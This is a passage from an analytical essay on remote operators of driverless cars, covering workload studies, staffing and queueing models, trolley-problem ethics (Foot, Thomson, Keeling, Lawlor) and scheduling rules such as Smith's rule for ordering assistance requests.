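*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an operator could get through the queue faster by taking several requests at once. The 23 participants were aged 18 to 28 and had no experience of remote control. In a simulation, one to four automated vehicles reached motorway road works at the same time and could not continue alone. The participant had 120 seconds to guide all of them through.

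Participants guided the vehicles using three methods. In path planning, they picked one of up to three paths that the system proposed. In waypoint guidance, they clicked on points, which the software joined up. In trajectory guidance, they drew the path with the mouse. Each person tried every method with one, two, three and four vehicles, handling 30 requests in total.

Participants missed more requests and left them unattended for longer as the number of vehicles grew. Performance declined least with path planning. It was worst with trajectory guidance, especially when there were four vehicles. The amount of manual input each method required explains much of this. Without zooming out, a participant had to draw at least ten strokes to get one vehicle through, compared with setting waypoints seven times or choosing three paths. To get four vehicles through in 120 seconds, a participant had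 to draw a stroke every three seconds or choose a path every ten.

| Vehicles needing help at once | Workload (20-point scale) | Deviation from the middle of the lane |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 100 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 117 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 134 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 125 |

The deviation score adds up the average distance from the lane's centre along the whole course, so a higher score means worse steering. Most of the decline in steering had already occurred with two or three vehicles.

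Colley and colleagues conclude that one to three simultaneous requests may be a suitable range, and they lean towards two because they report the highest satisfaction at that number. The case for two is weak because they state that lower scores on their satisfaction scale are better, but then read the higher score for two requests as greater satisfaction. If the criteria are speed and accuracy, the rest of the evidence favours one request at a time.

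The experiment also shows where parallel work could save time. Handling four requests at once in 120 seconds is no faster than handling them one after another in 30 seconds each. The operator saves time only by turning to another vehicle while the first follows its path, and then has to remember to come back. This may be worthwhile for manoeuvres that take 45 seconds or more, but it saves no time on a yes-or-no question about a dark traffic light.

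Conditions were close to ideal in some respects, with rested participants, a single type of problem and no network delay. But professional operators would have had more practice, so the absolute numbers could be better or worse in a real control room. The differences between the methods should change less, because each method requires a different number of inputs.

One participant wanted the screen to switch to the most urgent case automatically. Eye tracking suggests this would help, because people with several requests looked mostly at the vehicle they were guiding and spent only a few percent of their time looking at the list of waiting vehicles. Wolf and colleagues recommend separating the fleet manager from the remote operators for this reason, since one person can't build up a detailed picture of a single scene and also keep track of the whole fleet.

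### Watching without being asked

Psychologists use the term situation awareness for a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Drivers inside a car update theirs constantly. Remote operators have to build it from video each time they take on a new vehicle, and if they monitor a fleet, they have to maintain it for several vehicles at once.

Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University studied how many vehicles a person can monitor if someone else does all the helping. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), 24 participants watched three, five, seven or nine simulated vehicles drive through streets modelled on Coventry and flagged those that needed an operator. Situation awareness was best with five vehicles, and overall performance was best with five to seven. Participants could cope with nine during a short surge. With three,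 they tended to micromanage and called for help when the vehicle was fine.

This is far below Waymo's ratio of about 43 vehicles per operator. The figures are compatible because Waymo's operators wait for requests and do not watch each car. A company with dozens of vehicles per person therefore relies on the vehicles to detect their own problems. If a car does not detect that it has stopped in front of a fire station, an operator is unlikely to notice.

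*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) looks more closely at the unnecessary interventions in the same study. Participants could see how long each vehicle had been stationary and, usually, a written reason. They sent help in 92% of cases when a vehicle requested it, and left the vehicle alone in 94% of cases when it did not. However, the longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely they were to intervene, whether or not it needed help (correlation 0.83). More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out.

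Normally the frame around a vehicle's video turned amber after the vehicle had stood still for ten seconds. When Bogg and Birrell left out this alert, participants intervened more often, both in real problems and in harmless stops. The researchers had expected people to miss more problems without it. They attribute the result to the alert reassuring people that the vehicle was "aware" of its situation. The alert therefore helps prevent unnecessary interventions but is a risk in a real breakdown. Adding more messages would not easily solve this, since participants told Coventry University's researchers that too many became distracting.

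These trials lasted 15 minutes and used recorded video, so no participant saw an intervention make matters better or worse. If the pattern also holds in practice, it could make a queue grow, because waiting makes stops longer, longer stops prompt monitors to call for more help, and the additional calls lengthen everyone's wait.

### Staffing models for a whole fleet

Published estimates of how many people a teleoperation centre would need differ widely. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports one of the lowest, by Goodall. He assumed that software drives every vehicle in the United States, needs help once every 397 hours, and takes up five minutes of an operator's time each time. On those assumptions, 19,072 operators working in shifts could support all 101 billion hours of American driving a year.

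Under these assumptions fan-out is 4,765, more than a hundred times Waymo's actual ratio. The gap comes largely from the figure of 397 hours, the average time between disengagements of Waymo's system in California in 2018. Disengagements, in which automated driving stops and a person takes over, are much rarer than brief requests for help with something like a closed lane. Goodall's number is a fair estimate for a future in which cars rarely request help of any kind.

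*The work organization in teleoperated driving* (Grabbe, Brettschneider and Bengler, 2024) describes another of his estimates, that fewer than 400 operators could replace 3.9 million Uber drivers if each request takes one to ten minutes. He chose the number so that a car would fail to find a free operator less often than a human driver becomes medically incapacitated. This standard is attractive because it compares the new risk with one that people already live with. However, it assumes that emergencies are independent, and a substation fire could make hundreds of cars need help at once, while it would not make hundreds of drivers fall ill.

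*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) drops this assumption and lets requests arrive in groups. Its example is a driverless taxi fleet, with data from New York's taxis and the 2018 disengagement reports of the robotaxi company Cruise. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles would need at most 1,000 operators, and possibly far fewer, even if requests came in batches of 500. The paper treats this as evidence that remote operation is efficient, but a company that needed nearly one operator per vehicle might save little money compared with putting a driver in each.

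*An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) finds no single best ratio of trucks to drivers for trucks that need a remote driver whenever they move. The saving comes from switching drivers from idle trucks to those that are ready to leave. How many trucks each driver can serve this way depends on the fleet's size and operating hours, and on how long the customer will let a truck wait.

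Grabbe and colleagues ran the most detailed simulation of operators at work. Each operator was responsible for one, five or ten automated shuttles on a 20-kilometre urban route that takes an hour without interruptions. Shuttles needed about three, six or nine takeovers an hour. Remote assistance took two to four minutes per case and remote driving took three to five, and the operator worked more slowly with too little or too much to do. In half of the set-ups, a dispatcher monitored the shuttles and passed requests to the operator.

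That made 18 combinations. The researchers ruled out two as hopeless from the start and ran the other 16 a thousand times each. Only three kept the operator's average workload in the range they considered manageable:

- five shuttles with few takeovers and no dispatcher
- five shuttles with a medium number of takeovers and a dispatcher
- ten shuttles with few takeovers and a dispatcher

Operators with a single shuttle were bored in every version. Even in the three manageable combinations, shuttles had to wait for an operator and arrived very late.

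The fan-out formula explains this. Three takeovers an hour means one for every 20 minutes of driving. With the simulation's mix of tasks, a takeover lasts between just under two minutes and just over three and a half, so fan-out is between 6 and 12. Ten shuttles per operator, which some companies consider ideal, is close to the limit or beyond it. An operator can feel comfortably busy at this point while shuttles are already waiting, so workload alone is a poor guide to how many vehicles to assign.

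The exact numbers deserve little weight because Grabbe and colleagues took the takeover rates from interviews with seven experts and had to assume how much each task adds to an operator's workload. Each operator also had a fixed group of shuttles, so operators could not help each other. For larger fleets, the researchers suggest flexible assignment and keeping operators on standby for peaks in demand.

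### Ways to shorten the queue

In the worked example, a company could get rid of the lasting queue by changing any one of the four inputs:

| Input | At present | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| Operators on duty | 70 | 119 |
| Driving time between requests | 3 min | 5.4 min |
| Handling time | 30 s | under 17 s |
| Vehicles in service | 829 | 490 |

One remedy is to add staff, but filling 49 more posts around the clock would take about 200 more people on 40-hour weeks, to cover an emergency of a few hours. On an ordinary day, with half an hour between requests, only 14 of the 119 operators would be busy. That is expensive, and if the assumptions of Grabbe and colleagues are right, long idle periods also make people slower when something happens. Standby operators cost less, but they help only if they can log in before the queue has formed. A blackout could also hit their homes, so it is better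 to check beforehand whether they could still log in.

Pooling operators across cities makes queues less common without adding staff. Suppose ten cities each have 40 cars and seven operators, with the run and handling times of the worked example. Chance alone produces a queue in each city about a third of the time. If all 70 operators serve all 400 cars, there is a queue only about 4% of the time, because a busy moment in one city usually coincides with a quiet one in another. Pooling helps even more in a local blackout, when operators elsewhere have time to spare. But all the cities then share one queue, so a passenger in Phoenix may have to wait because of a blackout in San Francisco. Operators must also know the rules and streets of more places. Pooling doesn't help when a software fault stops cars in every city.

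Reducing the number of questions, as Waymo now does by marking a region as blacked out, is probably the best way to handle blackouts. In the example, the cars would have to ask about 45% fewer questions. But no person checks the intersections where the car no longer asks. This does little harm if operators used to approve nearly every crossing and their few refusals made no difference to safety. If those refusals prevented crashes, asking less shortens the queue but makes the cars more dangerous. Waymo has the records to work out which is true but has not published them.

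Reducing the time per answer has a similar drawback. Better tools can speed up operators without affecting the quality of their decisions, as the advantage of path planning over drawing suggests. But simply pressing operators to answer in 17 seconds instead of 30 would give them less time to understand the scene, and a wrong answer may bring the same car back into the queue a minute later.

In the model, suspending part of the service has surprisingly little effect on the number of moving cars. Withdrawing 339 vehicles, which reduces the number on the street from 829 to 490, lowers the number driving at any moment from 420 to 410 and cuts the delay from 2.9 minutes to about 35 seconds. The delay falls only once the 339 vehicles have left the street, and they leave much faster if the company withdraws them before all 70 operators are busy.

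## Is the remote operator's choice a trolley problem?

When every operator is busy, helping one vehicle means leaving another to wait, and someone in or near the waiting vehicle may be harmed. This looks like the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about a runaway vehicle that will kill either five people or one. Roff (2018) complains in *The folly of trolleys* that people often bring it up first when they hear about the ethics of driverless cars. The comparison matters in practice because someone who redirects a danger onto another person needs a better justification than someone who has to choose whom to help.

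### The runaway tram and the scarce drug

The trolley problem comes from *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967), which describes the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. Foot thought it obvious that the driver should steer towards the one man. She wanted to know why it would be wrong for a judge to have an innocent man executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages, when one man would die instead of five in both cases.

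The paper also describes doctors who are about to give a patient a massive dose of a scarce drug. Five other patients arrive, and a fifth of the dose would save each of them. Foot thought the doctors should save the five and let the one die.

She explained these judgements by distinguishing the negative duty not to injure people from the positive duty to aid them. The positive duty is generally less strict.

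| Case | The choice | Duties in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Tram driver | Injure one or injure five | Negative against negative |
| Scarce drug | Aid one or aid five | Positive against positive |
| Judge and rioters | Injure one to aid five, or refuse | Negative against positive |

The tram and drug cases are easy to confuse because the numbers are the same and Foot gives the same answer to both. The difference becomes clear if the doctors have no drug and can make a serum only by killing someone. Foot says they may not do this, even to save several people. She also says a hospital may not save five patients by making a gas whose fumes would kill a sixth in another room, even though that death would be only a side effect.

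The tram is a trolley case, a choice in which sparing some people from harm means redirecting that harm onto others. The drug is a rescue conflict: several parties need help, nobody can help them all, and helping one leaves another without help. (Philosophers disagree about whether the larger group should always win in a rescue conflict, but both sides agree that it is a choice about aid.)

### Thomson's bystander

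*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) made the puzzle harder. In Thomson's version, the driver has fainted, and a passer-by can throw a switch that sends the trolley onto the side track. She kills one person if she throws it and lets five die if she does nothing. If killing one were always worse than letting five die, she would have to leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought she was allowed to throw it. For Thomson, the trolley problem is to explain why the passer-by may do this when a surgeon may not cut up a healthy man to give his organs to five patients.

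Thomson answered that the passer-by redirects an existing threat from five people to one, by means that do not themselves violate anyone's rights. Suppose a ceiling is about to fall on five patients. According to Thomson, we may not hold it up with a mechanism that releases lethal fumes into a sixth patient's room. But if lethal fumes are already drifting towards the five from the building next door, we may deflect them towards the one. *The Trolley Problem*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Colorado, describes this as the difference between introducing a harm and redirecting one.

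Thomson later concluded that the passer-by may not turn the trolley. According to a chapter summary by Oxford University Press, she imagines that the passer-by could also turn it onto herself. Morality doesn't require her to sacrifice her own life, so she may not sacrifice someone else's instead, and the same holds when she can't turn the trolley onto herself. Shaver objects in *Character and the Trolley* that five people die if she does nothing, and that most people think this is worse. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* also concludes that her later view is mistaken. Since even the textbook example of a permissible redirection is disputed, there is good reason not to base an operator's instructions on it.

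Writers on driverless cars often use a broader definition. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) defines a trolley case as one in which a vehicle must choose between two actions with known outcomes, either action distributes benefits and burdens over at least two parties, and neither satisfies the interests of all of them. The choice facing Foot's doctors meets these conditions, except that no vehicle is involved, and so does an operator's choice between two endangered taxis if the outcomes are known. The broad definition is harmless in a paper about crashes, but it does not separate injuring people from failing to help them, and that difference matters most in a control room. Thomson kept the two apart, noting that the philosopher John Taurek, who had asked whether numbers should count, was concerned with whom to save, not with whether we may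 harm one person to protect five.

### Six premises

To show that remote operators face trolley cases in the narrow sense, one would need six premises:

1. Two or more vehicles face serious harm at once.
2. A person could prevent each harm.
3. The person can attend to only one vehicle.
4. There is time to act.
5. The vehicles have no safe fallback.
6. Choosing one vehicle inflicts harm on the others.

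"Vehicles" here includes the people inside and anyone they endanger or obstruct.

In remote assistance, premise 1 is rarely true on an ordinary day, because a car waiting in front of some cones is just a nuisance. The premise is much more plausible in a blackout or a system failure. In Wuhan, several cars with passengers inside were stationary in fast traffic at the same time.

Premise 2 holds only if the car has a working connection and can move. The Wuhan cars may not have had a working connection. Nearly all the stopped Waymo cars in San Francisco turned out to be able to move.

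Premise 3 is true of a single operator while they are handling a request. It is true of a company only when all its operators are busy and the dangers are too near for one operator to handle the requests in turn. If an answer takes ten seconds and two cars are each a minute from danger, the same operator can help both.

Premises 4 and 5 are hard to satisfy together, because a car about to hit someone has no safe fallback but also no time to wait for human help. At 30 mph it travels 134 metres in the ten seconds an operator spends understanding the scene, and network delay adds to that distance. A car that can wait for an answer has usually stopped, and a stop is what the minimal risk condition is meant to provide. Keeling reports that the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has made a similar point about the driving software itself. A car is unlikely to face a dilemma at a speed slow enough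 for it to make a meaningful choice, and at higher speeds it is unlikely to have the control to choose. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, doubts for a similar reason that a car could hand such a dilemma to the driver inside it. A remote operator is in a worse position than that driver, because they first have to understand the scene from video.

Both premises do hold in one group of cases, where a car has stopped somewhere dangerous, such as the fast lane of an elevated road, and other traffic could hit it, possibly minutes later. The passengers are still at risk even if the stop is called a minimal risk condition.

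Low speed limits such as Tesla's remove most of the trolley cases that remote driving might otherwise create by giving the operator more power. If the driver takes one second to react, the signal takes half a second to travel both ways, and the car brakes hard on a dry road, it stops in about eight metres from Tesla's cap of 10 mph and in less than a metre and a half from 2 mph. An operator who can see two possible victims can nearly always spare both by braking, so a trolley case would also need the brakes to fail.

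### Leaving someone without help

Suppose, though, that the first five premises are true. Two cars are in danger, one operator could save either but not both, and the operator picks the first. According to premise 6, the operator has then inflicted harm on the people in the second car. But they would have suffered the same harm if the operator had stayed at home that day, whereas the man on the side track in Thomson's case would have been unhurt if the passer-by had stayed away. The operator's choice is therefore like the doctors' choice about the drug.

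The premise can still be true when the cars share a road. Telling one taxi to pull forward out of an intersection may put it in front of another, or across the only lane an ambulance can use. The operator has then created an obstacle. But the harm comes from the particular instruction about where to drive, not from helping one car first, and a different instruction might avoid it.

"Failing to help" is arguably too mild a description of the company's conduct, because the company, unlike a stranger, put the passengers in danger and promised that someone would answer. Foot pointed out that a man who lets his child starve may be guilty of murder, just as if he had used poison. But she also held that he may not murder someone else to get food for the child. Even a very strict duty to help therefore does not carry the same permissions as a duty not to injure.

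Thomson has an example that fits even better. A surgeon, overworked because several of his assistants are off sick, carelessly gives five patients a drug that destroys their organs. If he lets them die, he will have killed them, but he is still not allowed to cut up a healthy visitor to save them. By the same reasoning, a company that caused an emergency by employing too few people has done something worse than fail to help, but this does not allow its operators to endanger a bystander to resolve it.

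### Four situations in the control room

Sometimes two robotaxis have stopped at the kerb, each with a passenger who wants to get home, and only one operator is free. Neither passenger is in danger, so the operator is just deciding who waits a few minutes longer. This happens all the time, and it becomes a rescue conflict only if something changes, for instance if one passenger falls ill and blocked traffic keeps anyone else from reaching her.

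Suppose one robotaxi is blocking an ambulance and another is stopped on a railway crossing. This is a rescue conflict, because moving either car doesn't change the danger from the other. The choice may not be difficult. If each car takes 30 seconds to free and the next train is more than a minute away, the operator can free both in time. If the train is 40 seconds away, the operator has to free the car on the crossing first, which delays the ambulance by 30 seconds. The choice becomes hard when freeing a car takes several minutes, or when the operator doesn't know when the train is due or how ill the patient is.

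Half of this situation is real, since a disabled Waymo car did stop an ambulance in San Francisco. How often two such emergencies coincide depends on whether they have a common cause. Suppose a fleet has one a day and each takes two minutes of an operator's time. If they are independent, two will overlap about once in two years, and another operator will probably be free. If a blackout causes 20 of them in three hours, there will be about four overlaps that evening, when everyone is already busy. (The numbers are invented.)

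The third situation is harder to classify. An operator is already driving a stranded car out of a traffic lane by remote control when a second car gets into worse trouble, and nobody else can help either car. To help the second car, the operator has to stop driving the first. This means abandoning the first car, and how serious that is depends on where the operator leaves it.

If the operator leaves a car that can reach the kerb by itself, it merely goes back into the queue, but if the car is still standing where it broke down, the operator has started to help and then stopped. Foot compared the scarce drug case to a hospital ward that cannot devote all its resources to one patient when ambulances bring in the victims of a multiple crash. In a reply printed straight after her essay, Elizabeth Anscombe gave a more exact example, in which three people are needed to run a machine that keeps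 one patient alive, but could save several others if they left. Anscombe thought they could rightly stay or go, and Foot thought they should save the greater number, but neither equated leaving the machine with killing the patient.

But the operator may have moved the car from the shoulder side of the road halfway across a second lane. Letting go there is much closer to injuring the passengers, because the operator's own driving put them in danger. Foot distinguished failing to prevent something from removing an obstacle that had been holding it back, as when someone pulls a plug and lets the water run out. She set the second kind aside without saying how bad it was. A sensible instruction would be to stop the car safely before leaving it, unless the other danger is far greater.

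Abandonment in this full sense must be very rare at the American companies that have described their practice, because they avoid remote driving or use it only as a last resort. It could be more common in China if WeRide and Apollo Go rely on remote driving, as Changing Lanes reports. A milder version could happen anywhere: an operator breaks off an answer to deal with something more urgent, which normally leaves a stationary car waiting a little longer.

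Finally, suppose a moving car is heading for a group of people and the operator can spare them only by steering it towards one person. This is a trolley case, and it matters who was driving. An operator who already had control is like Foot's tram driver, who will injure someone either way. An operator who takes over from the software is more like Thomson's passer-by, except that the operator's job is to keep the car from hurting people. Thomson acknowledged that some people would see a difference between the passer-by and a driver whose company had made him responsible for everyone the trolley might harm.

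Under present practice, the chance that a remote operator will face a trolley problem is close to zero. The brakes would have to fail while the car was moving faster than any company that has described its system lets a remote operator steer. The connection would have to hold, the operator would have to understand the scene within a second or two, and the software would have to accept a path that leads to a person. If the taxi were empty, as taxis often are between rides, the operator could steer it into a wall instead.

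A command to the whole fleet resembles the tram case more closely than any choice an individual operator is likely to face. If a company discovers a software fault that makes its cars ignore some pedestrians, it can order every car to stop at once, which protects the pedestrians but leaves some passengers stopped in fast lanes, or it can let the cars drive on until they find somewhere safe to stop. Either way, its own vehicles endanger people, so Foot's advice to the tram driver, to do the least injury possible, applies. Managers would probably make this decision, and they can prepare by giving the cars a stop command that includes leaving the traffic lane.

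### What unlikely cases are good for

Keeling argues that an imagined case can be useful even if it never occurs, so trolley cases can be worth discussing even if operators almost never face them. The claim that discussing such rare cases is pointless is one of four objections he rejects in his defence of trolley cases for driverless cars. The ideal gas law, for example, describes a gas whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but engineers can still use the law to learn a good deal about real gases. Similarly, an artificial case can isolate one morally relevant feature of an action, and that feature may also appear in ordinary situations.

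Keeling's own example is a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. A driverless car could brake and let him hit the crowd, or speed up and hit him, killing him but protecting the crowd. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake. If so, the amount of harm cannot be the only thing that matters, because braking leads to more harm.

This supports a limit on what remote operators may do to shorten the queue. They may leave a car waiting because another needs them more, but they must not wave a car through a crossing they haven't checked, because that puts other road users in new danger. A rule that counted only delays would treat these decisions alike if they saved the same people the same number of minutes.

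By contrast, Mirnig (2022) argues in *What's the Matter with Vehicle Automation Ethics?* that dilemmas don't belong in the design of a vehicle's decision-making at all. This argument has some merit in remote operation, where more staff, or cars that clear the lane before stopping, can prevent conflicts that no operator's choice would resolve. But it leaves open what an operator should do when prevention fails.

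Another objection is that trolley cases produce explicit rules, whereas driving software increasingly relies on neural networks trained on data, which contain no such rules. Keeling accepts that this defeats one use of trolley cases, the attempt to write formulas for crashes. The philosopher Derek Leben, for instance, proposed that the car should choose the action that gives the worst-off person the best chance of survival. The car doesn't have those probabilities, and its software may not be built to apply the formula. Keeling answers that a moral theory can identify what makes an action right without serving as instructions to follow at the time. Engineers and philosophers can use it when they design the system.

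The objection is much weaker in a control room, where both the operators and the software that assigns requests to them can follow a written rule. But an operator who has ten seconds to answer doesn't have time to weigh negative duties against positive ones, so the company has to weigh them beforehand.

### When nobody knows the outcome

In standard trolley cases everyone knows who will die, but on a real road there are only probabilities. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, whom Keeling quotes, think that reasoning about risks differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes, and that answers about trolleys therefore do not carry over.

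Keeling replies with the usual model of decisions under risk. List the ways the world might be, and for each one write down how likely it is and how good or bad the result of an action would be. The best action has the greatest sum:

probability₁ × value₁ + probability₂ × value₂ + …

Trolley cases help to settle the values, but not the probabilities. For example, the operator of the robotaxi on the railway crossing might learn from a timetable that there is a 5% chance of a train in the next two minutes. But the timetable can't settle whether a death that an operator causes should count as worse than one that an operator fails to prevent. Keeling is right that someone has to answer that question too, with or without uncertainty.

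Roff identifies another difference between the trolley problem and driverless cars. The person at the switch decides once, while a driverless car makes a long series of decisions, each based on incomplete information and predictions about what will happen next. This difference matters even more for a queue of requests, because an operator who picks the wrong car can often correct the mistake ten seconds later, and a new picture may show that the waiting car has driven off by itself. A rule for operators therefore has to cover both how to set the order and when to change it.

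Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, think this kind of choice arises throughout ordinary traffic, because any manoeuvre shifts some risk between road users. A car that keeps further away from a truck on its left, for example, drives closer to a cyclist on its right. They call this a "continuous trolley problem".

In one survey, a representative sample of Germans were asked to position a driverless car between two other vehicles, using a slider with 99 steps. A crash was least likely in the middle, and any crash would kill everyone involved. On average, participants placed the car closer to the vehicle with fewer people in it, and they did much the same when they imagined themselves as the car's passenger. They accepted a slightly higher chance of a crash to make a worse one less likely. The effect was modest. With five people on one side and one on the other,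 the car's average position shifted by roughly nine steps compared with one person on each side. Only 1,807 of 4,104 people answered both control questions correctly and took part, so the remaining sample may not have been representative. The survey also shows only what people prefer, which does not by itself justify acting on those preferences.

In remote operation, the risk view blurs the distinction between parked cars and endangered ones. Each extra minute in a live traffic lane slightly raises a passenger's chance of being hit, so whoever decides which car gets help first also decides how long each passenger bears that risk. This still isn't a trolley case, because helping one car removes its risk without passing it to the next.

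The answers an operator gives are different from the choice of whom to help first. When an operator lets a car cross a solid line to get around some cones, people in oncoming traffic take on a small risk for the sake of those in the car. The same is true when an operator clears a car to cross at a dark traffic light. Of all the choices in remote assistance, these come closest to redirecting harm, and operators make them routinely, even when there is no queue.

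### A moral question or a political one

Himmelreich has a more basic complaint about trolley cases. They are about what one person should do, but the hard questions about driverless cars concern everyone who uses the streets. People disagree about morality, and a city still has to find an arrangement they can live with. He thinks these questions come up in everyday situations, such as at crosswalks, and that extreme cases are a distraction. In an interview in Justice Everywhere's *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, he said philosophers had often let public discussion set their agenda.

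Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, agree with him about politics but think he does not go far enough, because he still presents his proposals as ethics. For them, a moral question is about what I should do with regard to other people's interests, such as when I am driving and my brakes fail. A political question is about what we should do, given our shared ends and the means we have, such as when a legislature decides how all cars should be programmed.

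This distinction works well for remote operation. An operator with two urgent requests on the screen and no instructions has to make a personal moral decision. Whoever writes the rule that sorts requests for thousands of cars decides on behalf of passengers, pedestrians and ambulance crews, most of whom have no contract with the company. All of these people have a good claim to a say in the rule. At present companies write these rules themselves, and the people who wait behind a stopped robotaxi usually don't know what the rules are.

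Keeling accepts that a solution needs broad public acceptance but denies that this is enough, since a majority might approve of something immoral. Suppose a city voted to always help paying customers before people stuck behind the cars. A patient in a blocked ambulance would still have a valid complaint. Moral argument is still needed to rule out such proposals, and the choice among the rest can be made politically.

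### Lawlor's case against swerving

Lawlor defends trolley cases and uses them to argue that a driverless car should stay in its lane and brake, even if the passer-by may turn the trolley. The car should swerve only if it can do so without putting anyone else at risk. Many critics of trolley cases might like this conclusion.

In his main example, seven people are waiting to cross a road. One correctly judges that she can reach the far lane before a car arrives, and runs. Five follow her too late and are in the car's path, while the seventh stays on the pavement. The car cannot stop in time. It can brake and hit the five, swerve one way and hit the woman who got across, or swerve the other way and hit the person on the pavement. Almost everyone rejects the last option, although it would kill one person instead of five. If the same numbers of people were on three railway tracks, there would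 be no obvious reason to reject it.

Lawlor's explanation is that the pavement is a safe space, where people can rely on cars not to drive, even in an emergency. He extends this protection to anyone who is somewhere they are allowed to be, including the woman in the far lane and the passengers of a driverless car.

The protection limits what a car may do to save others, but doesn't oblige it to make safe spaces as safe as possible. If another vehicle is veering towards pedestrians, a driverless car should not ram it to protect them, since that would endanger its own passenger. The protection would usually rule out a remote operator steering a car towards one person to spare a group. It would not rule out parking an empty robotaxi behind a stranded one as a barrier, as long as approaching drivers could see it in time. It also doesn't govern the order in which operators answer requests, because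 an operator who leaves a car waiting isn't driving anything into a safe space.

Lawlor's view becomes harder to accept when the risks are very unequal. He considers a car with five passengers and a truck in its path. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 90% chance of a collision, in which each passenger has a 40% chance of dying. That makes 1.8 expected deaths. If it swerves, a pedestrian on the pavement has a 1% chance of dying, or 0.01 expected deaths. He still says the car should not swerve. He compares the case to a surgeon who could save five patients by a procedure that carries a 1% risk of killing a healthy man who has not agreed to it. Most people would forbid the operation. But cutting into someone's body is objectionable even when it does no lasting damage, and pedestrians already accept some risk from traffic in return for having roads. These differences make the comparison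 too weak to justify a choice with 180 times as many expected deaths.

He does allow a car to impose a negligible risk, and says only that the limit must be well below 1%. Remote operators work in this range. If an operator approves a thousand crossings at dark traffic lights in one evening, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash, the total risk is about one in a thousand, though each driver on the cross street bears only a tiny part of it. The risk may seem negligible for each crossing but not for the whole evening, and a company with thousands of cars has to consider both.

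## Rules for deciding which request comes first

A priority rule sets the order in which operators take waiting requests. A company may write the rule down or build it into the software that assigns requests. Even a company that has never discussed priority has such a rule, because its software must assign each free operator to a car.

Deciding which request to handle first is a scheduling problem much older than driverless cars. *Elements of Scheduling* (Lenstra and Shmoys, 2020) compares pans waiting for a burner, ships waiting for a quay and planes waiting for a runway. In each case, there are more jobs than places to do them, so someone has to put the jobs in order. The best order depends on the measure chosen, and mathematicians have known it for some versions of the problem since the 1950s.

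Suppose that one operator receives four requests within a few seconds, in the order A to D. The weight is the cost of each minute that a request remains unresolved. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Request | Situation | Handling time | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Empty car in a side street | 1 min | 1 |
| B | Passenger stopped in a live lane | 2 min | 6 |
| C | Car blocking a fire engine | 4 min | 20 |
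| D | Passenger who feels ill | 1 min | 8 |

An order's score is the sum of each request's weight multiplied by the minute at which the operator finishes that request. A lower score is better. An operator who takes the requests in order of arrival finishes A at minute 1, B at minute 3, C at minute 7 and D at minute 8, so the score is 1 × 1 + 6 × 3 + 20 × 7 + 8 × 8 = 223.

| Rule | Order | Average finishing time | Weighted sum |
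|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | A, B, C, D | 4.75 min | 223 |
| Shortest first | A, D, B, C | 3.75 min | 201 |
| Two classes, with only A as routine | B, C, D, A | 5.75 min | 196 |
| Greatest weight first | C, D, B, A | 6 min | 170 |
| Greatest weight per minute of handling | D, C, B, A | 5.25 min | 158 |

The operator works for eight minutes in every case. The rules differ only in who waits.

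### Arrival order, short requests and urgency classes

Taking requests in order of arrival requires only a time stamp and, with one operator, keeps the longest wait as short as possible. However, it ignores the consequences of making each vehicle wait. In the example, the operator spends the first minute helping an empty car while a fire engine waits behind another car.

Karger, Stein and Wein prove in *Scheduling Algorithms* that taking the shortest request first gives the lowest average finishing time. Their proof swaps neighbouring requests. If the operator takes C just before D, swapping them finishes D four minutes earlier and C one minute later, and affects nobody else. The same swap improves any order that has a longer request directly before a shorter one. The rule suits a company that wants as few cars standing still as possible, but it puts the fire engine last because clearing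 its path takes the longest.

A third approach is to sort requests into urgency classes, serve the higher class first and use arrival order within each class. Operators can learn this quickly, and it works even when nobody can put a precise number on a delay. The result depends on where the company draws the boundaries between classes. With only A in the routine class, the sum is 196, because the stranded passenger is served before the fire engine. Adding a third class for B, between the emergencies and the routine requests, would reduce the sum to 170.

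Putting urgent requests in a higher class shortens their wait but lengthens the wait for routine ones, because it adds no capacity. For example, an operator might take a minute per request on average and receive nine requests every ten minutes, at random times, of which five are urgent and four are routine. If the operator takes requests in arrival order, the average wait for an operator is nine minutes. If the operator always takes urgent requests first, they wait 1.8 minutes on average and routine ones wait 18, but the average over all requests is still nine minutes.

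### The cost of waiting per minute of work

Serving requests in order of weight divided by handling time, highest ratio first, gives the lowest weighted sum. Schedulers call this Smith's rule, after a 1956 paper. The ratios are 8 for D, 5 for C, 3 for B and 1 for A.

The proof again swaps neighbours. Taking B before C delays the fire engine by two minutes, at a cost of 2 × 20 = 40. Taking C before B delays the stranded passenger by four minutes, at a cost of 4 × 6 = 24. C should therefore go first. In general, request j should go before request k if:

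weight of j ÷ handling time of j > weight of k ÷ handling time of k

This is why the ill passenger's request comes before the fire engine's, even though it has a much smaller weight. Helping the passenger first delays the engine by one minute, whereas helping the engine first would delay the passenger by four.

Smith's rule orders a fixed list of requests. For a queue that new requests keep joining, the equivalent is the c-mu rule, where c is the cost of waiting per minute and mu (μ) is the number of requests of that type an operator can finish per minute. The operator serves the request with the highest c × μ. If a request takes four minutes on average, μ is a quarter, so multiplying by μ is the same as dividing by the average handling time. Li, Gurushankar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Upon the generalized cμ rule*, note that this is the best possible rule if the cost per minute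 never changes, at least for a single operator who can interrupt one request for another.

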